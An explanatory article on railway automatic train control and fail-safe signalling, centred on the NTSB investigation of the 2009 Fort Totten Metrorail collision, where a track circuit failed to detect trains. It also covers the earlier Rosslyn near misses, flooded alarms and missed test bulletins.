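# What accident investigations of automated train control teach about trusting automated sensing

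## How railways detect trains automatically, and what counts as a dangerous failure

Automatic train control (ATC) is the equipment that detects trains on a railway, sets safe speeds and routes for them and, on some lines, drives them. A train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so drivers can't rely on sight alone to know that the track ahead is clear. Signallers once checked this by watching trains go past, but machines have done a growing share of the work for more than a century. A driver who gets a green light, or a permitted speed on a screen in the cab, is usually acting on what a machine detected.

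When automatic detection is wrong and a serious accident or near miss follows, an independent body normally investigates and publishes its findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency dating from 1967, determines the probable causes of transport accidents and issues safety recommendations. Britain's counterpart for railways, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes its work as independent of both the railway industry and its regulator. Neither body assigns legal liability. US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil actions for damages, a rule the agency prints at the front of *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). In the preface to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), RAIB calls it inappropriate to use its reports to assign fault or blame.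 The two bodies use the word "probable" differently. An NTSB probable cause is the agency's formal statement of why an accident happened. RAIB calls a factor "probable" if it thinks the factor highly likely but not quite certain, and "possible" if there is some evidence for it but much more doubt. It uses no qualifier for a factor it considers established.

### The track circuit

The classic train detector is the track circuit, an electrical circuit that runs through the rails themselves. Metrorail, the Washington metro, divides its main lines into electrically separate blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long, and each block generally forms one circuit. The NTSB describes how such a circuit works:

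1. A transmitter in an equipment room generates a coded audio-frequency signal and feeds it into the rails at one end of the block.
2. If the block is empty, the signal travels along the rails to the other end, where a pick-up device between the rails passes it back to a receiver in the equipment room.
3. The receiver filters and amplifies the signal, then checks its strength and its code. If both are right for that block, the receiver energises the coil of a relay (an electromagnetic switch), and the coil holds the relay up. Up means "clear".
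4. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles form a metal bridge between the two rails. The signal takes this easier path and no longer reaches the receiver at full strength. Engineers call the bridge a shunt.
5. Once the received signal falls below a preset level, the receiver cuts the current to the coil and the relay drops. Down means "occupied". After the last wheels have left, the signal gets through again and lifts the relay.

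Technicians can test the circuit by laying a 0.06-ohm wire across the rails in place of a train's axle. They also call this wire a "shunt."

The system is designed so that a "clear" indication requires a working transmitter, intact wires and rails, a working receiver and power at every stage. If a wire breaks or the power fails, no signal arrives, the relay drops and the block reads as occupied. Trains then stop even though the block is empty, which is a nuisance but puts nobody in danger.

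This method assumes that only an empty block can deliver the right signal to the receiver. The receiver measures a voltage but cannot distinguish its source, so a stray signal of the right strength and code will hold the relay up even with a train on the block. This happened at Fort Totten in Washington in 2009, where one Metrorail train ran into another. Metrorail's equipment calculated safe speeds only from the blocks occupied at that instant, so a train that was no longer detected did not affect the calculation, even if the block behind had registered it seconds earlier.

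### Protection, driving and supervision

Detection is only the input. On Metrorail three subsystems act on it, and most modern metros divide the work in a similar way.

Automatic train protection (ATP) is the safety-critical part, which keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. It calculates the highest safe speed for each train from the occupancy of the track ahead and the state of any junctions, then sends that speed to the train through the rails. The speed is zero if the train has to stop, and the limit also defaults to zero if the train receives no speed.

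Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, holding a speed and stopping at the platform. Automatic train supervision (ATS) manages routes and the timetable, and human controllers oversee it from a central control room. ATO runs the train at the lowest of three speeds: the ATP limit, the speed ATS has set for the timetable, and the speed allowed by the braking curve for the next station. Controllers can slow a train to even out the service, but they cannot change the speed commands that ATP sends.

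This division lets engineers concentrate their effort on ATP. If ATO fails and commands too high a speed, ATP brakes the train, and if a controller makes a poor decision about the timetable, ATP still keeps the trains apart. But nothing backs up ATP in the same way. On Metrorail, the controllers' screens relied on the same track circuits as the speed commands, so a false "clear" reached both the protection system and the people supervising it at the same time.

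### Trains that report their own position

Track circuits need equipment along the whole line, and they locate a train only to the nearest block. Many metros now use communications-based train control (CBTC). IEEE (2025), the engineering association that maintains the CBTC standard, defines it as continuous automatic control that locates trains precisely without relying on track circuits and keeps a constant two-way data link between train and trackside. The definition requires automatic train protection (ATP), while automatic train operation (ATO) and automatic train supervision (ATS) are optional.

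In the version of CBTC that the supplier Hitachi describes, the train reads transponders fixed along the track, measures its movement with a sensor driven by the wheels, calculates its own location and sends it by radio to a trackside computer. The computer then sets a limit that the following train may not pass. One such limit, according to Railway Signalling Concepts' *CBTC Moving Block Principle*, is the last reported position of the rear of the train ahead. This lets trains run closer together than fixed blocks allow. A track circuit responds to any axle in the block, however long the train is, but a CBTC computer has to calculate where the last carriage ends. If it uses too short a train length, it will treat the track under the last carriages as free. Trains that cannot report their position need separate detectors, often axle counters, which count wheels into and out of a section.

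Main-line railways in Europe are moving to ERTMS, the common European train control standard. The European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS* sets out the main parts of its protection component, the European Train Control System (ETCS). Balises, which are passive transponders on the track, give a passing train its position and data such as gradients and speed limits. An odometer measures the distance travelled since the last balise. On lines with radio signalling, a computer called the radio block centre receives the trains' positions and sends back movement authorities, which permit each train to travel over a particular stretch of line. A separate system, the interlocking, prevents staff from setting two conflicting routes at once. The train's computer uses the movement authority and the train's braking performance to calculate a permitted speed, shows it to the driver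 and intervenes if the driver exceeds it. Where automatic train operation (ATO) is fitted, it drives within these limits, as on a metro.

ERTMS does not necessarily replace older detectors. Under ETCS Level 2, the level that uses radio, a railway may, but need not, use train reports to determine which track is occupied (European Union Agency for Railways, glossary entry *LEVEL 2*, 2023). If it does, it needs each train's position and proof of the train's integrity, meaning that no carriages have come loose and been left on the line. The current EU rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), make integrity and length information optional on board unless the trackside system requires it.

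The newer systems depend on information about each train's location and length, the track layout, and the speed limits. On the Cambrian line in Wales, RAIB reports, the control centre builds movement authorities by combining trains' location and status reports with stored data on track layout, gradients, and permanent and temporary speed restrictions. Trains stop when a track circuit's signal is lost, but if a temporary speed restriction is missing from the database, the line looks the same as one that never had one, and trains go faster. Designers have to add an explicit check if they want missing data to stop a train.

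### Fail-safe design and the failures that escape it

The NTSB defines fail-safe design as the principle that the failure of a component must not put a system into an unsafe state. Railway engineers sort failures by whether this principle held. A right-side failure leaves the normal level of protection intact, according to *Right side failure* (2023) in the glossary of ERA, an EU agency. A wrong-side failure leaves traffic less restricted than the situation requires, according to *wrong-side failure* (2017) in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary. For example, a signal that stays red when it should turn green is a right-side failure, while one that shows green when it should be red is a wrong-side failure.

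The best-known British example is the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction in London, which RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) describes. Poor working practices during a resignalling project left a redundant, uninsulated wire loose near other circuitry. When the wire touched that circuitry, a signal showed proceed instead of danger, and 35 people died in the collision. The public inquiry led to stricter rules for designing, installing and testing signalling. These rules are still in force, but RAIB has since investigated six incidents in which people applied the standards or tests incorrectly. Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, classes accidents from signalling failures as rare but potentially catastrophic, so it wants railways to investigate every wrong-side failure thoroughly.

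A silent failure is one that gives the people relying on the system no effective indication that it has happened. An alarm is not effective if it sounds in an empty room or if staff cannot pick it out from thousands of false ones. Silent failures tend to be wrong-side failures, but the two categories are distinct. Staff soon notice a block that wrongly reads as occupied because trains queue behind it, whereas a block that wrongly reads as clear delays no trains. The retired signalling engineer Roger Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, cites European figures of just under 500 signalling wrong-side failures a year between 2011 and 2015. These figures include only the failures that somebody noticed. Short observes that if a signal wrongly shows "proceed" while nobody is in a position to see it, the failure will probably go undetected.

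Right-side failures also carry risk, because the railway still has to move passengers after the equipment has stopped the trains. It switches to a degraded mode, in which automatic protection is unavailable and staff run trains mostly by human procedure, with spoken or written instructions. In Metrorail's version, the operator drove with ATP cut out and nothing enforced the speed limit. The European Commission accepts in its regulation that failures which are harmless in themselves can create degraded situations, and that handling those situations may reduce the safety of the whole system. It plans to set a minimum average time between faults that force staff to isolate a train's protection, but the March 2026 text still leaves the value blank, marked as an "open point".

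### Safety integrity level 4

Engineers grade safety functions, such as train protection, by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* gives SIL 2 as typical for ATO and SIL 4 for main-line signalling, which fits the division of labour between driving and protection. SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ unsafe failures an hour. The EU regulation sets a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour for the ETCS equipment on the train and the same rate for the trackside equipment, although it accepts a less strict trackside figure if the service as a whole remains safe enough. At 10⁻⁹ an hour, a single unit running continuously would have one unsafe failure in about 114,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 such units would have one roughly every eleven years.

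The figure applies only to random failures, such as a component wearing out. It excludes design mistakes, especially in software, because nobody can reliably predict how many remain. The standards instead prescribe how engineers must specify, check and test the product, on the assumption that a strict enough process will keep design errors about as rare as random faults. The EU rate also covers only the hazard of a train exceeding the speed or distance limits "advised to ETCS", so equipment that correctly enforces a wrong limit has not failed in this sense. RAIB quotes a separate requirement that railways collect and allocate network data to a quality matching SIL 4, which is also a requirement on how people work.

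Short examined whether SIL 4 equipment achieves the failure rate it is meant to, counting failures caused by design errors. From published data on ERTMS on-board units and four makes of interlocking, he estimated 710 million hours of service, during which no unsafe equipment failure caused an accident. Zero accidents cannot prove a rate of zero, so he assumed there had been one, which gives 1/(7.1 × 10⁸), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour. He treats this as a reasonable upper bound. The support for it is fairly weak, because even if the true rate were that high, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no accidents over the same period.

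SIL 4, however, limits the rate of unsafe failures, most of which hurt nobody. To estimate how many failures occur per accident, Short used British figures on trains passing red signals. From 1992 to 2001 there were about 200 potentially dangerous cases a year and four accidents in all, or one accident per 500 cases. Assuming between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he estimated 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures an hour, which is the range for SIL 2. When he added guesses for equipment he had been unable to count, such as axle counters, the estimate fell to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band, but he called that result a conjecture. The missing data could well account for the whole gap between his first estimate and SIL 4. Railways and suppliers keep failure records that might settle the matter, but Short did not expect them to publish any.

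## Fort Totten, 2009: how a track circuit stopped detecting trains

The collision near Fort Totten station in Washington began with a wrong-side (unsafe) failure, which a track circuit's fail-safe design should rule out. At about 4:58 pm on 22 June 2009, Metrorail train 112, running in automatic mode, hit the rear of train 214, which had stopped on the same track about 2,900 feet short of the station. Nine people on train 112 died, including its operator, and 52 people went to hospital. The last car of train 214 broke through the front of train 112 and destroyed about 63 feet of the lead car's interior, 84 percent of that car's length.

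The NTSB ruled out the weather, the track, the trains' brakes and operator fatigue as causes. In the equipment room at Fort Totten, investigators found the relay for the block under the wreckage still energized, which indicated that the block was clear even though two trains were standing on it.

### A new part and a higher power setting

Metrorail's original track circuits came from the General Railway Signal Company (GRS), which Alstom later acquired. By the 2000s, parts were failing and spares were no longer available. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, was therefore replacing the circuits at selected locations with equipment from another supplier, Union Switch & Signal (US&S).

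WMATA divided the work into two stages. Its own crews first replaced the impedance bonds, the devices between the rails that feed the signal into the track at one end of a block and pick it up at the other. A contractor later replaced the transmitter and receiver modules in the equipment room. Between stages, a block operated with new bonds and old modules.

In the early hours of 17 June, a crew finished replacing the bond at the transmitter end of block B2-304, a 738-foot stretch of track about half a mile north of Fort Totten. The contractor was due to replace the modules in the week of 22 June, the week of the collision.

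The new bond had a slightly lower resistance than the old one, 132.6 ohms against 140.6. With it in place, the relay did not lift even when the block was empty, and the crew had to raise the transmitter power from 30 to 55 percent to lift it. The adjustment was routine. Technicians told the NTSB that they had to raise the power in about a third of such replacements, and 55 percent was well within the equipment's design range. The block also flickered between "occupied" and "clear" with no train on it, as it had on and off since December 2007. According to recorded data, it then failed to detect the first passenger train of the morning and almost every train for the next five days.

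### How the signal reached the receiver without using the rails

Each transmitter contains power transistors, which amplify the coded tone before it goes to the track. Amplifiers can also generate unwanted signals of their own, which engineers call parasitic oscillation. The GRS modules used an emitter follower amplifier circuit, which is notoriously prone to it. Alstom already knew of cases of continuous oscillation, but these had never affected train detection, and the company considered them harmless. At Fort Totten the oscillation came in pulses, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested the modules for pulsed oscillation, either at the factory or when they were installed.

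The pulses reached the receiver in five steps:

1. The transmitter for B2-304 produced its normal signal, an audio tone switched on and off in a code. Metrorail has eight such tones, between 2,100 and 3,900 hertz, and six codes, which switch the tone between 3.9 and 21.5 times a second.
2. Whenever the signal in the power transistors reached a certain strength, the transistors also gave off a short burst of oscillation. The bursts therefore kept time with the tone, and they stopped whenever the code switched the tone off.
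3. The bursts passed into the heat sinks, the metal parts that cool the transistors, and from there through the module and the equipment rack to other modules on the same rack and power supply.
4. The module that held the receiver for B2-304 also held the power amplifier for the adjacent block. That amplifier made the bursts stronger.
5. The bursts reached the receiver's detector. When they were strong enough, the receiver energised the relay, and the block read as clear.

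The receiver's code check would probably have rejected random electrical noise or a stray signal from a block with a different code. These bursts passed because the block's own transmitter had timed them, and the check could not detect that a correctly coded signal had arrived by the wrong route. The rack had become a second path from transmitter to receiver, and a train's axles could divert only the signal in the rails.

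### What the tests found

After clearing the wreckage, investigators laid a 0.06-ohm shunt across the rails at three places in each of the five blocks before B2-304, and the block's relay dropped every time. They then repeated the test in B2-304, which trains normally enter at the receiver end and leave at the transmitter end. The relay dropped when the shunt was at the transmitter end, stayed up when it was in the middle, and alternately dropped and lifted when it was at the receiver end.

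The investigators also tried a plain wire with almost no resistance, which diverts more of the signal than the standard shunt does. The track circuit failed to detect that in the middle of the block too. This is strong evidence that the signal keeping the relay energized was not coming through the rails.

The NTSB then varied the transmitter power. The block failed to detect trains at 55 percent, the setting the crew had left. The oscillation did not cause a loss of detection at 30 percent, the setting before the bond was changed, or at 60 percent. The crew could therefore have avoided the failure by setting the power slightly higher, but they had no way of knowing that. A simple rule about power settings would not have helped either, because in other modules the oscillation sometimes appeared after an increase in power and sometimes after a reduction.

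Investigators also looked for other explanations. They found no sign of tampering, and the relay and both bonds met their specifications. But water had partly filled the manholes along the cable route, and the insulation on the bond cables had less than half the resistance that a draft WMATA standard required. Rust had also connected an old maintenance telephone line to the metal of the trackside boxes, and the line was carrying some of the signal from B2-304. This gave the signal another possible path around the rails, but the signal on that line was too weak for the receiver to accept.

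WMATA officials said in July 2009 that they had replaced every component of the suspect circuit but the problem had persisted, according to IEEE Spectrum's *National Transportation Safety Board Issues Urgent DC Metro Safety Recommendation*. According to a later update from the investigation in METRO Magazine, the first two replacement modules showed anomalies similar to those in the originals, but the next two did not. These results fit a weakness common to many modules rather than a single worn-out component.

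### Why five days passed without a collision

Based on Metrorail's usual timetable, more than a thousand inbound trains crossed track circuit B2-304 between the morning of 17 June and the collision. The circuit failed to detect almost all of them, but two features of the system kept them from harm.

The first was the length of the block. A six-car train is about 450 feet long, so it is wholly inside a 738-foot block only while its front covers the last 288 feet. Before that, the previous block still detects its rear, and afterward the next block detects its front. At 45 mph, a train covers 288 feet in a little over four seconds. If the equipment sent too high a speed to a following train during those seconds, it soon corrected the command.

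The second was momentum, which carried most trains through the faulty block. Metrorail sends speed commands only into blocks that read as occupied, so a train that B2-304 failed to detect received no command, its permitted speed fell to zero, and it began to slow down. Most trains were moving fast enough to roll into the next block, B2-301, where the equipment detected them and sent a speed again. The operator saw a brief loss of speed commands, which was common on Metrorail, and there is no record that anyone reported it.

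A train was in danger only if it stopped with its whole length inside B2-304. A rough calculation shows which trains would do that. In the NTSB's reconstruction, which assumes normal service braking, train 112 covered 279 feet in the last 13 seconds before its first stop. At a constant rate of braking, that gives

a = 2d/t² = 2 × 279/13² ≈ 3.3 feet per second per second,

or about 2.25 mph of speed lost every second. The distance needed to stop from speed v is then v²/2a, which comes to 204 feet from 25 mph and 660 feet from 45 mph.

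The calculation also depends on where the train loses its speed command. Train 214 entered the block at about 25 mph and stopped with its front 471 feet inside. If it braked at the same rate, it started braking about 267 feet in. The table assumes that every train holds its entry speed until that point, then loses its command and starts to brake.

| Speed on entry | Distance needed to stop | Where the front would stop | Result |
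|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 130 feet | 397 feet into the block | The last 53 feet of the train are still in the previous block, which detects it |
| 25 mph | 204 feet | 471 feet into the block | The whole train is inside B2-304 and undetected |
| 45 mph | 660 feet | 927 feet on, beyond the end of the block | The train enters the next block at about 24 mph, and that block detects it |

On these assumptions, only trains that entered at about 24 to 38 mph would have stopped undetected. Train 214 was close to the lower limit. Its rear was between 20 and 50 feet inside the block, depending on whether the position is calculated from the train's length or from the marks the collision left on the rails. If it had stopped a little earlier, the previous block would have kept detecting it and train 112 would probably have stayed where it was.

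The result depends heavily on where trains lose the command. If they lost it at the entrance to the block, a train at 45 mph would stop 660 feet in, wholly inside the block, while one at 25 mph would stop with more than half its length still in the previous block. The shunt tests suggest that trains lost the command further in, because the block sometimes still detected a shunt at the entrance. The point probably varied from train to train.

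### The collision

Train 214 was moving slowly because the line was congested. An earlier equipment problem had delayed traffic, and train 110 was standing at the Fort Totten platform ahead. The control system allowed train 214 to run at 45 mph as it approached track circuit B2-304, but its operator was driving manually and had slowed to about 25 mph. WMATA's rules required automatic mode at that hour. The NTSB concluded that B2-304 was failing to detect trains in both manual and automatic mode, and that congestion could have made a train in automatic mode enter the circuit just as slowly.

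The train control system recorded when trains entered and left each block, and the NTSB used these records to reconstruct the movements of both trains.

| Time (pm) | Train 214, in front | Train 112, behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | Slowing on the approach to B2-304 | Speed command drops from 55 mph to 0, and the train brakes |
| 4:57:02 | Front is 29 feet short of B2-304, which already reads as occupied | Almost at a stand; stops about a second later |
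| 4:57:19 | Stationary inside B2-304, which reads as clear | Stationary |
| 4:57:20 | Stationary | Speed command returns to 55 mph, and the train starts automatically |
| 4:57:39 | Has disappeared from the controllers' screens | Accelerating |
| 4:58:08 | Stationary | Has hit train 214; the collision cuts power to the track |

A track circuit responds slightly before a train reaches it, which is why B2-304 read as occupied at 4:57:02. The system was working correctly then and was holding train 112 at a safe distance, but within the next 17 seconds it stopped detecting train 214.

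Once the track circuit stopped detecting train 214, the train received no speed commands, so it defaulted to zero speed as a fail-safe and stopped in the block that could not detect it. The equipment that calculated the speed for train 112 kept no record of earlier occupancy, so it registered no occupied block ahead and sent train 112 a 55 mph command until the impact.

Train 112 covered about 2,450 feet in the 48 seconds after it restarted. Its operator pressed the emergency brake button before the collision, but too late to stop. The train had no data recorder, so its speed at impact is an estimate. The NTSB calculated 49 mph from the damage to the cars, but elsewhere gives the speed as at least 44 mph.

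### How common the fault was

In August and September 2009, WMATA's engineers examined 96 other track circuits. They began with those whose records showed suspicious timing, then added others from the same equipment rooms. In 20 of the 96, pulses from a transmitter were reaching a receiver, as at Fort Totten. The sample was bound to overstate how common the fault was, because the engineers had started with suspect circuits.

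A later, larger survey covered 1,482 circuits between late October and the end of December. Technicians looked at the signal on an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws an electrical wave on a screen. A clean wave meant no oscillation, and an evenly thickened one meant continuous oscillation, which was harmless. If the wave was thicker only at its peaks, the transmitter under test was producing pulses of its own. If it was thicker at irregular places, the pulses were coming from another module.

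Technicians found 208 circuits with pulses in the transmitter but not in the receiver, and another 82 in which the pulses had reached the receiver. Together these were about a fifth of the circuits tested. In only eight of the 82 did the pulses exceed 400 millivolts, WMATA's limit for a signal arriving from another module. Technicians brought those eight below the limit by adjusting the transmitter power.

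Eight in 1,482 is a small proportion, but it applies only to the power settings the circuits had at the time. B2-304 had detected trains until a routine change of setting made it miss nearly all of them. A later adjustment might have done the same to any of the other 74 circuits, and to some of the 208. WMATA's new procedure called for the oscillation test after changes to a circuit but set no regular interval for it, so a fault that developed between adjustments could have remained for some time.

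The NTSB called the remaining oscillation an unacceptable risk to passengers. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA's general manager, the NTSB asked WMATA to permanently remove every module of that generation and to test regularly for pulses in the meantime. As a temporary measure, Alstom had suggested fitting the amplifier leads with ferrite chokes, small magnetic parts that suppress high-frequency interference. In July 2010, WMATA had not started fitting them and was waiting for formal engineering instructions from Alstom.

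Six other American transit agencies used GRS track circuits. Alstom tested a limited sample of modules of the same generation on other railways and found no sign of the fault. It also reported no pulses in its two later generations of module, which suggests the weakness was specific to the older design.

The investigation also found another way a Metrorail block could read as clear with a train on it. Where the surface of the rail has worn into ripples, passing wheels can produce electrical arcs, which can generate frequencies that resemble the block's own signal. WMATA's engineers considered this harmless because the arcing ends when the train stops. The NTSB disagreed and asked for a safety analysis that covered every foreseeable way the system could fail to detect a train. A 1980 analysis had traced the events that could lead to a collision on Metrorail but had left out failures of the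 train control equipment.

### Whether mixing suppliers' parts was to blame

Many of WMATA's technicians suspected the combination of US&S bonds and GRS modules. One told investigators that the mismatch was common knowledge on the railway, and that problems followed every time a crew installed one of the new bonds. In a 2004 letter, Alstom had warned its customers against combining its products with other companies' parts. Alstom's manager for train detection products said he had asked for the letter to mention track circuits because of WMATA's plans.

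The NTSB rejected the explanation that the new bond caused the fault, although the timing seemed to support it. The agency found no evidence that B2-304 had been missing trains immediately before the crew changed the bond, and the circuit missed nearly all of them afterwards. But the modules from B2-304 produced the same pulses with the US&S bonds connected and with a simulated load in their place, so the bond was not generating the fault. The survey also found pulses reaching the receiver in 82 circuits, all of which had GRS bonds as well as GRS modules. A circuit near Rosslyn station that lost trains in 2005 and almost caused two collisions had GRS bonds and modules too, and its old modules had the same oscillation.

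The NTSB also pointed to 26 circuits that combined US&S bonds with GRS modules and had shown no detection problems, but this is weaker evidence. In the full survey, pulses reached the receiver in 5.5 percent of circuits. If mixed circuits had the fault at the same rate, a group of 26 would still be free of it nearly a quarter of the time. The 26 circuits make it unlikely that mixing parts often caused the fault, but they don't rule out that it sometimes did.

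The history of another block, B1-245, on the outbound track south of Fort Totten, is more informative. It began failing to detect trains in December 2007, after a crew fitted a US&S bond at its receiver end and raised the power. The failures continued after technicians put the original GRS bond back in January 2008, after they fitted another GRS bond at the transmitter end, and after they fitted US&S bonds at both ends in 2009. WMATA replaced the GRS modules in August 2009, and the records show no further failures up to the start of January 2010.

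The new bond played a part at Fort Totten because it led the crew to raise the power. The NTSB found that the higher power would have done no harm if the modules had not been oscillating. Alstom wrote its letter in response to a freight derailment that it blamed on another supplier's part, and the letter contained no information about whether these bonds and modules would work together.

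## Fort Totten: the warnings that existed and why nobody acted on them

For five days nobody realised that the track circuit at Fort Totten was failing to detect trains, although WMATA's central computer was recording the evidence. WMATA had a program to find such failures in its records and a test to find them on the track. Its engineers had developed both in 2005, after the same kind of failure almost caused two collisions near Rosslyn station.

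### Rosslyn, June 2005

On 7 June 2005, the equipment that identifies trains at Rosslyn, where two lines divide, stopped working, and controllers had to set the routes themselves. During the evening rush a controller sent a train the wrong way, and the trains behind it backed up in the tunnel from Foggy Bottom. One of them stopped inside track circuit C2-111, a 900-foot block about halfway between the two stations, and the circuit failed to detect it.

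The next train was running in automatic mode and kept receiving speed commands. Its operator saw the train ahead, realised that his own was not slowing and pressed the ordinary stop button. He estimated that he stopped about 50 feet short. When the trains moved again, his took the place of the one in front, and the circuit failed to detect his train too. The operator of the third train used the emergency brakes and stopped about 20 feet short of it.

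The operator who stopped at 50 feet thought he had a problem with speed commands and reported it to the control centre as one. The train control engineers learned of the incident by chance. About an hour and a half later, one of them was discussing the routing fault with the maintenance desk when he overheard someone mention a train braking hard in the tunnel. He asked for the data, and he and two colleagues established that C2-111 was failing to detect trains in the middle of the block. They immediately restricted that stretch to one train at a time.

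The engineers' best explanation was an electrical fault between the cables to the two ends of the block, which ran side by side, touching, for about 3,100 feet along the tunnel wall. Such a fault could have carried the signal from transmitter to receiver without it reaching the rails. The engineers could not finish testing this, because the circuit began detecting trains again as soon as they cut a tie that held the cables together. They saw no damage on either cable. WMATA then replaced the bonds, the cables and the electronic modules, which made the block safe but left the cause unknown.

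One engineer kept the old modules in his office and examined them with a spectrum analyser, which measures the strength of a signal at each frequency. The analyser only measured up to 100 kilohertz, too low to pick up the oscillation that would later disable the circuit at Fort Totten. He did notice noise on the peaks of the wave on an oscilloscope, which the NTSB considers consistent with that oscillation. Investigators found the oscillation when they tested the same modules in August 2009. WMATA's archived data, which began in October 1988 and had gaps, showed intermittent losses of detection on C2-111 from the start, so the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains for more than 16 years before anyone noticed.

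The mistaken diagnosis mattered because a damaged cable affects one tunnel, while a weakness in the modules could affect any block that used them. But WMATA's two main responses, a computer program and a new test, did not depend on the diagnosis, and either could have found the fault at Fort Totten.

### The loss-of-shunt tool

The program, called the loss-of-shunt tool, searches the computer's records for trains that seem to leave a block too soon. A train moving from one block to the next occupies both for a few seconds, until its last wheels leave the first block. WMATA's engineers assumed that a four-car train could never make this crossing in less than three seconds. If a block changes to "clear" less than three seconds after the next block changes to "occupied", or before it does, the circuit must have failed to detect the train.

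A four-car train is about 300 feet long, so it would have to travel at 68 mph to clear the boundary in three seconds. Suppose such a train runs at a steady 45 mph (66 feet per second) through a 900-foot block A and into block B, and a faulty circuit in block A stops detecting it after five seconds.

| Time since the train entered block A | Working circuit | Faulty circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A changes to "occupied" | A changes to "occupied" |
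| 5.0 seconds | No change | A changes to "clear" with the whole train inside |
| 13.6 seconds | The front enters B, which changes to "occupied" | The front enters B, which changes to "occupied" |
| 18.2 seconds | The last wheels leave A, which changes to "clear" | No change, because A already reads as clear |

The tool ignores the working circuit, where A clears about 4.5 seconds after B becomes occupied, but reports a loss of shunt for the faulty circuit, where A clears 8.6 seconds before B becomes occupied. The method tests circuits using ordinary passenger trains and doesn't require anyone on the track. Its main limitation is that it works on past records, so a circuit has to miss at least one train before the tool can find the fault.

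The engineers ran the tool every week at first. After about a year they wrote down the procedure and handed the tool to the maintenance department, recommending that the department use it once a month to analyse three hours of peak service across the whole system. At the NTSB's hearing in 2010, WMATA's superintendent of communications said that staff had told him they were running it monthly and some managers had said weekly, but when he asked for the documentation, there was none.

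A monthly check could easily have missed the fault in B2-304, which had been failing to detect trains for five days. But B1-245, the block south of Fort Totten, had been failing to detect them since December 2007, so about 18 monthly checks could have found that fault. On 24 December 2007, somebody wrote in the equipment room's log that the B1-245 circuit would not shunt with a train in it, and in January technicians temporarily took it out of service. Anyone who had run the tool after the later repairs would have learned that changing the bonds had not fixed the fault, and might have suspected the modules.

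### The shunt test that technicians did not know about

WMATA's standard instruction for testing a track circuit dated from 1982. A technician laid a 0.06-ohm shunt across the rails 10 feet inside the transmitter end of the block and checked that the relay dropped. At Rosslyn, the engineers discovered that a circuit could pass this test and still fail to detect trains in the middle of the block. On 19 June 2005, WMATA issued an engineering bulletin and safety notice that also required a test with a shunt in the middle. In it, WMATA warned of a "non-indicating failure mode" in which the ends of the circuit behaved almost normally.

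B2-304 failed in just this way, so the old test would have passed it and the 2005 test would have failed it.

Another bulletin, in October 2006, covered blocks where crews had fitted a US&S bond to a circuit with GRS modules, the combination used at Fort Totten. It called for three shunts, one at each end and one in the middle. If the crew could not get the circuit to pass, they had to put the old bond back.

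The NTSB interviewed five technicians and a supervisor. None knew of the 2005 bulletin, although all six had been working on Metrorail's train control when WMATA issued it. Only one technician was vaguely aware of the 2006 bulletin. The supervisor knew about it but thought it applied only to a special high-current type of bond. He had written his own installation instructions because WMATA had not provided any, and they referred crews to the 1982 test. The form on which technicians recorded the results had boxes for shunts at the transmitter and receiver, but not in the middle. In December 2008, WMATA wrote a replacement procedure that included all three positions, but it was still a draft when the trains collided.

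WMATA required employees to sign a sheet acknowledging receipt of each bulletin. The agency kept the sheets for two years, so by 2009 it could not establish who had signed for either bulletin. The superintendent of communications said distribution at the time had probably been "uneven".

The NTSB had addressed this problem after a 1996 collision at Shady Grove station, when it recommended that WMATA require operations staff to sign that they had received, read and understood the notices meant for them. WMATA adopted the rule, and the NTSB closed the recommendation in 1997. Whether or not all six employees signed in 2005, they did not change how they tested. A manager could have discovered this by watching a crew at work, but the NTSB found that management had not done so.

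The engineers relied on the new test. WMATA's systems engineer knew that crews often had to raise the transmitter power after fitting a US&S bond. He told investigators that this had not concerned him because he had been told that crews were verifying the circuits with three shunts.

The leader of the crew that replaced the bond on 17 June 2009 said she had used three shunts, as a personal preference, and that the circuit had detected each one. Her supervisor had seen her use two, but never three. The NTSB concluded that if she did use three, she placed none of them in the middle of the circuit, since B2-304 never detected a shunt there afterwards.

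The recorded data allow another explanation. While the crew was working, the block was flickering, which Metrorail staff called bobbing, and the relay seldom stayed up for more than 30 seconds. It began to stay up for minutes at a time only about nine minutes before the first passenger train. A technician who placed a shunt in the middle of the block during the flickering might have seen the relay drop for an unrelated reason and thought the test had passed. Because of the flickering, the NTSB could not confirm or disprove her account from the records.

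### Thousands of alarms a week

WMATA's control centre also received warnings. A central computer collected the status of Metrorail's roughly 3,000 track circuits once a second. The Advanced Information Management (AIM) software grouped adjoining occupied blocks into trains and displayed them on the controllers' screens. It issued a "failed occupied" alarm if a block read as occupied with no train next to it, and a "failed vacant" alarm if a train seemed to jump over a block that stayed clear.

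The software could therefore detect a missed train, and the NTSB concluded that it would have raised an alarm each time B2-304 gave a false indication. But it was already issuing about 5,000 failed-occupied and 3,000 failed-vacant alarms a week across the system, an average of one every 76 seconds. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms, and a bobbing circuit could set off a series of them.

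WMATA had dealt with the volume of these alarms by classing them as "minor". Staff had to acknowledge and delete major alarms themselves, but if nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A coloured symbol stayed on the controllers' track diagram for as long as the software classed the circuit as faulty, then automatically changed back to normal. Between trains, the software had evidence of a fault at B2-304 only when the block was bobbing.

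A count of alarms by circuit would nevertheless have made B2-304 stand out at once. The circuit missed about a thousand trains in five days. If each missed train set off one failed-vacant alarm, B2-304 alone produced about a third as many as the whole railway normally did in a week. The 100 or so circuits that produced most of the alarms would have averaged no more than about 30 failed-vacant alarms a week each. But the controllers saw the alarms one at a time, for up to a minute each.

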